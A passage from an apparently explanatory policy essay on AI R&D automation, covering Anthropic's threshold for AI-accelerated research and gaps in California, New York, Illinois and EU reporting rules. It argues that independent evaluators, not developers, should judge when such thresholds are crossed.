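Chan and colleagues draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) for incident reports and funding independent measurement. Chan wrote that paper with four other researchers.

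Companies already publish some of these figures voluntarily. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A rise in this share is one of the two signs of onset. The other is the pace of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic removed METR's estimates of that pace from the public assessment. Outsiders can therefore see that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster the algorithms are improving as a result.

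The law does little to fill this gap. Chan and colleagues find that the main reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the developers decide what to measure.

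New York's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An AI system that made research five times as fast, as its developers intended, would not obviously count as such an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a system that a company keeps for its own research.

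Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That may be too late, because within a week of METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had all moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

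### Who judges the threshold

Anthropic wrote its threshold, gathered the evidence, judged the result and decided what to publish. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether its risk assessments are adequate, and the officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder. The company repeatedly revised the threshold's definition as its models approached it. Its stated reasons for the April and July changes are sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could give equally sensible reasons for changing it. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report more or less concedes several objections without changing its conclusions.

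Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that any threshold could work well. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. Another participant said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines at all, but almost all favoured more transparency.

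The best defence of Anthropic's threshold is that it produced transparency, though not a pause. Because the definition was public, Cotra could apply it and reach a conclusion four days before the company announced its own. Anthropic then put its conclusion in a prospectus, where it could be legally liable for misleading investors. Advocates of new laws or an international agreement can now cite a date on which a leading developer said that it expected AI to double the pace of progress. Earlier company policies have influenced legislation, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

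This defence is persuasive, but it depends on somebody else acting. METR's assessment had already led forecasters to change their predictions and commentators to call for a subpoena, but no law required any official to respond to the assessment or to Anthropic's announcement. A government could change that by requiring a response when the threshold is reached, such as an inspection or the waiting period that Amodei proposed.

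Anthropic gave up little by making its announcement. But if announcing an acceleration meant that a company had to stop work for 90 days, the company would have a reason to define acceleration more narrowly, measure it more slowly or wait for more certainty. The stronger the consequence, the less sensible it is to let the developer decide when it applies. Officials would need evaluators who see internal models as soon as employees start using them and who can publish findings without the company's permission.
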